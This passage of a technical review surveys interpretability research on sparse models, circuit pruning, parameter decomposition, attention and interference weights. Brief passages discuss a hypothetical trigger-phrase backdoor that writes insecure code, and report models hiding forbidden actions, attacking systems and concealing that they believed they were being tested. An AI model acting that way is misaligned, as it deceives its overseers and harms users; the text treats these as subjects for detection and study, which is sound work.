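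That would be much harder for the circuit that counts nested brackets. Its main components have 283 connections, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Still, this circuit gave them a stronger test of their understanding. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give 0.01. If this account is right, the model should fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did, even with no nodes removed. Dense models of similar ability also failed.

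The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not yet scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable. Some superposition also remains. In harder tasks, several nodes often represent one concept together and also do other things, though less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to any model.

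A readable sparse model doesn't explain the dense models people use, so Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that one model could run the early layers and the other finish with nearly the same predictions as the dense model alone.

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for a double quote to the value it has for a single quote, used the bridge to translate the change, and applied it to a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The bridge therefore maps to directions that influence the dense model's answers, but the two models could still compute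 those answers through different connections. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridged models to study interference weights in dense ones, which would require the two models to match more closely than these experiments tested.

### When pruning creates a new circuit

Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out, Drori also found that a circuit can be small and interpretable without being faithful to the model.

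One task used prompts such as "when Rita went home," which the model should continue with "she". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the model had to answer "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability above 95% on the nonsense answer, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created it by choosing which nodes to remove. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, so some could produce the nonsense answers by chance.

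Nodes also changed roles after pruning. In one circuit, a node separated questions from statements, but its activation in the full model did not predict whether a sentence was a question. In the pronoun task, the full model had a head that attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended to all tokens equally. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names.

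The clearest failure came from sentences with two people, in which the final pronoun refers to the first. Drori pruned the model on sentences where one person was male and the other female. A circuit can solve these by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The second method fails when both people have the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second method.

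Normalisation explains some of this. As in self-repair, it enlarges the contributions that remain after an ablation, so a few nodes can produce a confident answer that originally required many. When Drori froze the normalisation at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Freezing the normalisation improved the results on same-gender sentences in one model but made them worse in a smaller one.

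Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault, and that the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. The criticism may also apply less strongly to the original circuits, because Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with averages, while Drori set them to zero to get smaller circuits. Drori thinks that averages might have been more faithful, but that the circuits would then have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The bracket-counting prediction also held in the full model, which would be unexplained if the circuit were an accidental product of pruning.

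A stricter test could catch many of these false circuits. A pruning method can leave out two nodes that cancel each other, even though the model uses both. Removing only one of them would reveal the problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a circuit with many combinations of the excluded parts present or partly present. They choose some combinations at random and find others by adversarial search, in which an optimiser looks for the combination that does the most damage. They expect the problem to affect any circuit found by masking without such a search.

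### Describing one weight at a time

Besides pruning a sparse model, researchers can study its individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a short description of when a single weight matters. They removed one nonzero MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, for example by checking whether the previous token was a quotation mark.

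To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function returned true. The recovery is the share of the increase in loss that this undoes. The inverse is the share undone by restoring the weight only where the function returns false. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse:

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.001 nats. If restoring it only where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only where the function is false leaves an increase of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. The function must also be true at no more than half of all positions, because a function that was always true would give full recovery without explaining anything.

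| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The language model wrote its functions from the text used in the first column, so that column shows how easily a description can fit by chance. On new text, the sparse models did far better than the dense ones. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights passed, counting only weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats. The dense models had hardly any weights with an effect that large.

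None of this depends on pruning for a chosen task, so Drori's criticism doesn't apply. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had no reliable description. A description also identifies only where a weight matters, so we would need to examine the weight's neighbours to learn what it does there. Like the helpfulness measure, the method removes one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that compensate for each other.

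### Masking connections in a transcoder

An earlier project by Drori, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (2025), kept the original model and made the connections in its substitute sparse. The substitute has a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs and a sparse autoencoder for the output of each attention layer. Every virtual weight between two features gets a mask of 0 or 1, which stays the same on all text:

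target's input = sum over sources of (mask × virtual weight × source's activation)

A step function can't guide training because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Drori therefore used the mask's 0 or 1 values when running the substitute, but calculated the slope from a smooth version of the mask. The training loss penalizes each connection that remains and measures how well the features reproduce the model's activations, both when their inputs come from the original model and when they come only through the masked connections. Another term keeps the masked version close to the ordinary one, which makes it less likely to produce the same activations in a different way.

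Drori tested this on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. As expected, the reconstruction improved when each feature could have more connections. It remained poor even with no masking, because each layer received the errors of the layers before it. Many features never activated. Standard dictionaries trained in the same way also had many inactive features, but the masked version had even fewer active ones.

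Drori looked most closely at a run with about 100 connections per feature. Many features and connections seemed to make sense. One feature responded to capitalised words after "of", but it had 169 incoming connections, which is a lot to read. Drori doubted that the results gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary sparse autoencoders, though the post does not include that comparison. Drori also expected features with fewer than about 20 connections to be clearly easier to understand.

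Masking removes a connection from the substitute but not from the original model. If two unrelated features have a virtual weight of 0.6 and are never active together, the mask can remove the weight without causing any error. If they are sometimes active together, the original target still receives that input, so removing the weight makes the reconstruction worse. Because the substitute is trained to reproduce the model's activations, training favors keeping a connection that the model would do better without. At best, masking removes the irrelevant interference weights and keeps the harmful ones.

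Some complexity also comes from the dictionary. If it has no "animal" feature in an earlier layer, a later feature that responds to animals in general might need separate connections from features for elephants, lizards and cats. Each connection would be useful, so no mask could remove it without a loss. The substitute also takes its attention patterns from the original model, and the masks don't simplify how the model computes them.

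### Narrow channels between attention heads

Changing the units can make connections easier to read without any new training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied GPT-2 small, where earlier work had already identified heads that help complete the sentence about Mary and John. They first tried to find connections between these heads with a composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2021:

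composition score = size of W₁W₂ / (size of W₁ × size of W₂)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of two heads in different layers, and a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A high score means the later head reads from many of the directions the earlier head writes to. But pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition, a standard way to express a matrix as a sum of simpler parts that don't overlap. Each part reads one direction and writes one direction, and a head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them. If all 64 are equally strong and a later head reads only the direction that one of them writes, the whole matrix scores 1/8, while that part alone scores 1. In a real model, accidental overlaps with the other 63 parts can hide more of the signal.

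The separate parts gave much clearer results. Some heads in the circuit reduce a later head's attention to "John". In one of these heads, one part's score with the later head was five standard deviations above the average for the head's 64 parts. Removing the highest-scoring part from such a head generally reduced this effect by 7% to 14%, though for one head it made little difference. Merullo and colleagues then found almost the whole circuit from the weights, but they already knew which heads to look for. They did not find similarly narrow channels into the keys of later heads.

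This shows that useful information can pass between layers through only one or two dimensions, even when a score for the whole matrices looks like noise. But singular value decomposition splits a head into at most 64 parts, which are determined by the shape of the matrix. If a head performs more than 64 computations in superposition, some parts must combine several of them.

### Splitting the parameters into components

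Parameter decomposition allows more parts than the matrix has dimensions, and chooses them by their effect on the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at Goodfire, write each weight matrix as

W = u₁r₁ᵀ + u₂r₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each component reads the direction r and writes the direction u, and Δ is whatever the components leave out. Training is meant to produce a set of components in which only a few matter on any given token, so that each has a limited role.

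Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey have helped develop three versions of the method. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, each component was as large as the whole model, which took too much memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced components to pairs of directions and tested them with random ablations. The newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds the search for the most damaging ablation and a penalty on components needed too often.

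A second network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every component on every token. Training then multiplies each component by a number between g and 1, so a component with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from 0 to full strength. Δ always has an importance of 0. The loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's, plus penalties that push the importances towards zero.

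The method must therefore count two components as important if they cancel each other. This requirement also discourages memorising, in which a separate component reproduces the right output for each training example and counts as unimportant for all the others. Such components would interfere with other examples whenever a test left some of them on.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the first full language model to be decomposed this way. They provided 38,912 components, of which training used 9,972. The model needed an average of 205 components per token. The table gives the loss when they ran the model with different components, always without Δ. The last column shows how much of the original training would have produced an equally good model.

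| Components in place | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the components with some importance raises the loss by 0.23 nats, which lowers the geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token by about a fifth. These components therefore capture much, but not all, of what the model does.

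When Bushnaq and colleagues used the standard training objectives, their parameter components gave a lower loss than transcoder features for the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives. The methods differed more clearly when each was given more units. The number of parameter components in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This suggests that the number of components reflects something about the model.

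### Six components or 150

The same study shows how much a circuit can depend on how researchers test it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components needed for this prediction, first by removing all the other components at once and then by using random and adversarial ablations. The table shows the probability of "her" for both circuits.

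| Circuit | All other components removed | Others at random strengths | Worst combination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 components | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 components | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components form two readable paths. One carries information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other recognises "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. Together they do better than the full model, which is a warning sign because they leave out the components that suppress other possible words. When the optimiser restores a harmful mixture of the excluded components, the prediction fails. Using random ablations alone to find the circuit did not prevent this. The resulting circuit had 14 components and also fell below 0.0005.

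Even the larger circuit is incomplete, since the worst combination still lowers the probability to 0.443. The researchers traced only its strongest paths rather than trying to explain all 150 components. The larger circuit is difficult to read, but it shows what the model needs for this prediction more accurately than the easily read circuit, which is wrong.

Adversarial ablation can also be too strict. Unused components still make small accidental contributions because of superposition, and an optimiser can combine many of these into a large error. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the whole decomposition, they limit this by using one pattern of ablation for a whole batch of text. Even so, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of the search and 25 nats after 160. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens gives a loss of 10.8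 nats. They don't know how well a faithful decomposition should resist such a search, and suggest considering which ablations someone would want to make.

### Interference between components

Parameter decomposition explains where some interference weights come from. When an unrelated feature k overlaps with feature i, a useful connection from i to j also contributes to the virtual weight from k to j. In a list of virtual weights, this contribution looks like a separate connection. In a parameter decomposition with a component that reads i and writes j, it is a weak activation of that component when k is present. If that activation has no effect on the output, the component should have an importance of 0 on that token.

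The components and Δ add up to the original matrix, so the interference remains, but it has moved from the list of weights to the activations of the components. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that components interact with the model's activations more often than they matter for the output, and attribute this to superposition. The importance values can filter out these interactions, but only for one piece of text at a time. The training objective also compares the model with itself instead of with the correct next token, so it does not specifically penalize a component that makes the predictions worse.

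If a component in one layer writes u and a component in a later layer reads r, their virtual weight is u · r. Turner and colleagues note that these products will also contain interference, of the same kind as products of feature directions. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 768 residual dimensions, where two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of about ±0.036. With thousands of components, a few unrelated pairs will overlap by much more than that. Better components could reduce the number of connections that matter, but we'd still have to identify them.

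Bushnaq and colleagues edited a component that is active in emoticons by adding the unembedding vector for "o" to the direction it writes. The model then gave "o" a higher probability in emoticons, as they intended. But the edit also changes the component's direct weight to every token whose unembedding vector overlaps with that of "o". Fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects than this edit did. The researchers picked this example because the model had only a few components for emoticons, and they used the first editing method they tried.

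### Sparse factors of a finished model

Sparse Weight Decomposition takes much less computation. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a finished model's weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few of the matrix's input dimensions and writes to a few of its output dimensions. The method chooses A and B to make hAB close to hW for typical inputs h from a sample of text, so the limited number of nonzero entries goes towards matching W's outputs on inputs the model encounters. A version that uses no text minimises the difference between W and AB directly.

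For a single MLP matrix, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders while using less than 1% as much training data. Yan and colleagues then compared circuits for tasks such as completing the sentence about Mary and John, in models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B. Circuits built from their units generally needed fewer connections for the same performance. In GPT-2 small, they also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, but had to fine-tune the nonzero entries because the errors accumulated. The sparsity matters, because exact factors without zeros did not give the same advantage.

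Having fewer connections in this sense doesn't mean having less interference. Because AB is close to W, the connection between any two features through this matrix stays nearly the same, including any interference in it. The sparse connections also lead to individual residual dimensions or neurons, which often have several meanings in a dense model. Yan and colleagues tested their circuits by replacing the excluded units with their averages and, in one experiment, also with zeros. Both tests change all the excluded units together, so they could miss units whose effects cancel each other, as happened with the six components for "her".

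## Attention, cost and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a perfect test could label every virtual weight as useful or as interference on the training data. The useful weights still wouldn't describe the whole model, because the strength of many connections depends on the text. A source feature that reaches a target through an attention head contributes

contribution = source's activation × OV virtual weight × share of attention

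Only the OV weight is the same on every input. Because Ameisen and colleagues hold the shares of attention fixed in an attribution graph, the graph shows what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence on this answer in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it works mainly by directing attention.

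For some prompts, the graph leaves out what we most want explained, which is why the model attends to one token rather than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from features on the earlier "Sally" to the logit for "Sally", which shows little more than that the model copied the name. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and 1945 is option B, the graph has a similar edge from the token "B" to the answer "B". The model gets the answer right because it attends to the correct option, but the virtual weight behind that edge would be the same if 1945 were option C.

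### Where an attention pattern comes from

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. A head moves information from a key position to a query position, and its score for the two depends on the residual vectors at both. If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

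score = sum over query features i and key features j of aᵢ × bⱼ × (dᵢ · W_QK dⱼ)

Here a and b are the feature activations at the two positions, the d terms are feature directions, and W_QK is the head's fixed QK matrix. Biases and reconstruction errors add further terms. The part in brackets is a virtual weight, but it affects the score only when both features are active. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 feature-pair terms.

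Suppose a feature for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has an activation of 2 at the end of the prompt, a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 at option B, and the weight between them is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for B. If the three options' scores are otherwise equal and we ignore other positions, B gets 91% of the attention. If the "correct answer" feature were equally active at option C, B's share would fall to 49% with no change at B. The strength of a connection through a head therefore depends on the scores at all the positions the head can attend to. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms in the score for any pair of positions, but they have no automatic way to find the important negative ones.

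Many transformers also use rotary position embeddings, which make the match between a query and a key depend on the distance between their tokens. The weight between two features then changes with that distance, so a table with one number for each pair of features would be incomplete.

In the World War II example, the relevant heads generally attended to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this account by suppressing those features at option B and adding them at the wrong options. They could only partly trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

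For "Aunt Sally", the heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads read at "Sally", the copying stopped and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads for this. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they had to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating, as in self-repair.

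A list of connected features can fail to explain a model's answer if it leaves out the attention heads that connect them. For example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, fairly similar features on the word "banana" provide strong input to a later feature, which represents plausible properties in the first case and discordant statements in the second. The source features alone don't explain this difference, but different heads carry the connection in each case. One group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. Kamath and colleagues changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads. The same heads help the model accept 18+5=23 and reject 18+6=23.

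To find which heads carry a connection, the researchers had to limit how many layers apart the features could be. In a model with 16 heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one head or skip the layer, which gives 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible paths across five layers. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and measured connections only between neighbouring layers. But these features don't bridge the MLP's nonlinearity as transcoder features do, so the strength of a connection through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method explains more about attention but loses some of the fixed weights that could have described the model on every prompt.

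### Connections spread over several heads

A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes preliminary experiments with multitoken transcoders, which imitate an attention layer as an ordinary transcoder imitates an MLP. Each feature moves between positions using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. With every feature restricted to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

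Some of these features also seem to span layers. A dictionary trained jointly on the values from heads in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries to reach the same error. The OV virtual weight through one head may therefore be only part of a connection. If four heads each carry a quarter of a signal, a filter might discard all four weights as too small.

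Jermyn and colleagues considered attention patterns the main unsolved problem. They tried to reproduce them with matched pairs of query and key features, but couldn't do it accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. About 1,000 pairs, all involved in induction, contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others were available. Later that year, Kamath and colleagues published a feature-by-feature expansion that is exact apart from the error terms but has far more terms to read. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) instead look for low-dimensional signals that explain why heads attend to particular tokens. If these signals are common, a few directions could replace many of the pairs.

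### The number of pairs

A direct connection can only run from an earlier layer to a later one, which rules out slightly more than half of the 10¹⁴ ordered pairs among ten million features. The cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model covers 17 layers, so if the features were evenly divided among them, 47 trillion possible connections would remain. Storing their weights at two bytes each would take 94 terabytes. Each attention head would also need its own tables of OV and QK weights. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, three times as many, which would give nine times as many pairs.

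Testing all 47 trillion possible connections by ablation would take about 1.5 million years on one machine at one second per test. ERA and TWERA take far less compute, but only about 3,800 pairs are active on each token, so 150 million tokens could cover at most about 1.2% of the possible connections.

ERA, TWERA, effectiveness and helpfulness are all practical to compute for a few thousand selected weights, because we would only need to rerun the model on passages where each weight's source is active. Even then, we may not be able to tell whether a weight helps. The borderline weight in the earlier example needed about 7,000 uses, and collecting that many for an average feature in the 18-layer model would take around 800 million tokens of text.

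The harder problem is choosing which weights to test. Turner and colleagues randomly sampled 7,765 weights, about one in every 43,000 in their small model. A sample of the same size would contain one in 6 billion of the connections here. That could be enough to estimate what a typical connection does, but it would almost certainly miss a rare and important one. We would have to choose candidates with a score that takes less compute, such as TWERA, and would miss whatever that score misses, including complete inhibition.

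### Missing and divided features

All of these tests apply only to connections between features that the dictionary contains. A dictionary describes the residual vector as a sum of features plus an error, so a target that reads the vector receives

input = sum of (activation × virtual weight) + (target's encoder · error)

Suppose a target needs an input of 4 to activate, and the features supply 3 while the error supplies 2. The target activates, but the listed connections alone would not be enough to activate it. In an attribution graph, the error appears as a node with no inputs, so its contribution can't be traced any further back. Attention makes the problem worse because a score depends on two positions. If the features account for 80% of the relevant signal at each position, the pairs of features account for only 64% of the score.

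Kamath and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders on the residual stream partly because the two alternatives they tried, including multitoken transcoders, accumulated so much error across layers that it dominated the graphs. A feature missing from the dictionary has no entries in the table of virtual weights, so lowering a cutoff can't recover its connections.

Features can also be too narrow, which splits one connection into many. Between the first "Aunt" and "Sally", Kamath and colleagues found many edges that seemed to do the same thing, each connecting an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature through the same heads. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand in their diagrams to handle such duplicates.

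Splitting a connection into several also lowers the scores of each one. Suppose a broad source feature has a connection with an effectiveness of 0.001 nats, and a larger dictionary replaces that feature with 50 narrow ones, each active in a different fiftieth of the same contexts. If nothing else changes, each new connection has an effectiveness of 0.00002 nats. A cutoff between the two values would keep the original connection but remove all 50 replacements, although their combined effect is the same.

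If the target feature splits along the same lines, there are 2,500 pairs. The narrow features probably still point in similar directions, so most of these pairs have a virtual weight like the original one. But only the 50 matching pairs are ever active together. The other 2,450 have large weights that are never used, so they look like interference, even though they result from how finely the dictionary divides features. This could explain some of the unused connections in the 18-layer model. A larger dictionary usually reduces the reconstruction error but makes this kind of splitting more likely.

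Using the model's own neurons would avoid reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. In their tests, neurons in open-weight models generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is evidence that neurons are useful units, but it doesn't show which connections between them matter.

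Readable labels aren't enough to show that a connection is meaningful either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, and so found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. Among trillions of connections, some will look meaningful by chance. Running the same search on a randomly initialised model would show how many to expect.

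### Weights that ordinary text never uses

Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over a body of text, so connections that matter only on rare inputs score very low. Suppose a weight changes the loss by 2 nats, but only on one token in a billion. A user who knew the right phrase could trigger this effect every time, but its average is only 0.000000002 nats, less than a seventh of the average improvement per weight in Turner and colleagues' model. A sample of 537 million tokens, the number they used to measure effectiveness, would also have a 58% chance of not containing the relevant input.

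This makes it hard to tell interference from a useful connection that is inactive. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. Fine-tuning builds connections from that phrase to the insecure code, but they do nothing on ordinary text, so a test on such text would class them as irrelevant. Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning could reveal them without the phrase. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the original version and used the differences to help find hidden behaviours. This method requires access to the original model and wouldn't help find behaviours learned before fine-tuning.

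In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) raises the same concern about recent work on neurons at Goodfire. In one experiment, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters asks what text this was measured on, and suggests repeating the tests on nonsense, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation should predict what a model will do in new situations, and familiar text is a weak test of that.

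### Interference and adversarial examples

Olah and colleagues tentatively think that researchers can mostly ignore interference weights when they study alignment, which is about what a model has learned to pursue. One argument for this view is that we wouldn't expect training to build a strategy out of connections that don't lower the loss. If a model had learned to deceive its users, the connections it needed to do so would probably be among those that helped it during training.

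They are not fully convinced of the claim and say it needs serious scrutiny. Interference might still matter, though much less than the real weights. They also suggest that a global analysis of a model may be possible only if the claim holds, since reading the real weights alone would not be enough if interference had to be considered too. Interference weights are genuine connections in the model, and the note mentions a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail.

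In a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 0.2. If 50 unrelated features each have an activation of 0.05 and their overlaps with a target feature have random signs, together they typically raise or lower the target's value by about 0.07. An attacker can choose 50 features whose overlaps are all positive, and then the same activations add 50 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.5. Ordinary text would rarely contain that combination. If an attacker can choose any input, how often two features are active together doesn't matter, and the raw size of a virtual weight becomes a better guide to the danger than its effectiveness.

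Current evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from small models. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial examples exploit superposition and that training a model to resist them reduces it. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) investigated why, using the 2022 toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Half of the training loss came from inputs altered to increase the model's error. At all four sparsity levels tested, the models trained this way represented fewer features than ordinary ones. The features they dropped had more harmful overlap with the others than those they kept, which fits the hypothesis.

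In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every level of sparsity, while the ordinary model kept all 100 at the two highest levels. Elimadi interprets the weak features as "non-robust", meaning useful on normal inputs but easy to disrupt.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because in the sparsest setting the attack could drown out any weak feature, whether or not it overlapped with others. The strong features were scaled by 6.0 and the weak ones by 0.2. The size of the attack was a tenth of the average length of the input, or roughly 0.9 in that setting, which is more than four times the highest value a weak feature can have. The experiment shows that a model drops features it can't protect, but it doesn't separate the effect of interference from the effect of the features being weak.

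Elimadi acknowledges that the findings are limited to toy models. A direct test would be to remove the connections identified as interference from a language model and check whether attacks became less effective. If they did, interference would matter for preventing misuse even if Olah and colleagues are right that it reveals little about a model's aims. Preventing misuse and judging a model's aims can also be hard to separate in practice, because a model with good aims could still act badly on an input that activates the wrong features.

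### Whether to aim for a complete account

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by dividing models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team has moved away from this aim. Lindsey thinks a complete account of a model's mechanisms is difficult to achieve, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving more tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

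Much of the argument for preferring methods that work now is about urgency, and it would apply even if complete accounts were eventually possible. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less about how they reached an answer. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

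In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one of the newer methods, the natural language autoencoder. They train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method doesn't require virtual weights or a dictionary of features. However, it describes the model's state, not the connections that produced it, and the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

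Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had made a similar decision a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results.

Cammarata disagrees about the prospects, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study networks directly because most apparently mixed neurons have grown from one idea into related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". He also argues that the car detector in InceptionV1 is not an example of superposition. Its signal seemed to be stored among dog neurons, but Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, now says that no later neuron reads the combination. In a version of InceptionV1 with a changed architecture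 but the same size and training data, he found that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

Progress in language models is harder to measure. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He recently estimated roughly 90% for a newer model, though thezvi warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Olah, who worked with Cammarata on InceptionV1, has been more doubtful. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him saying that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".
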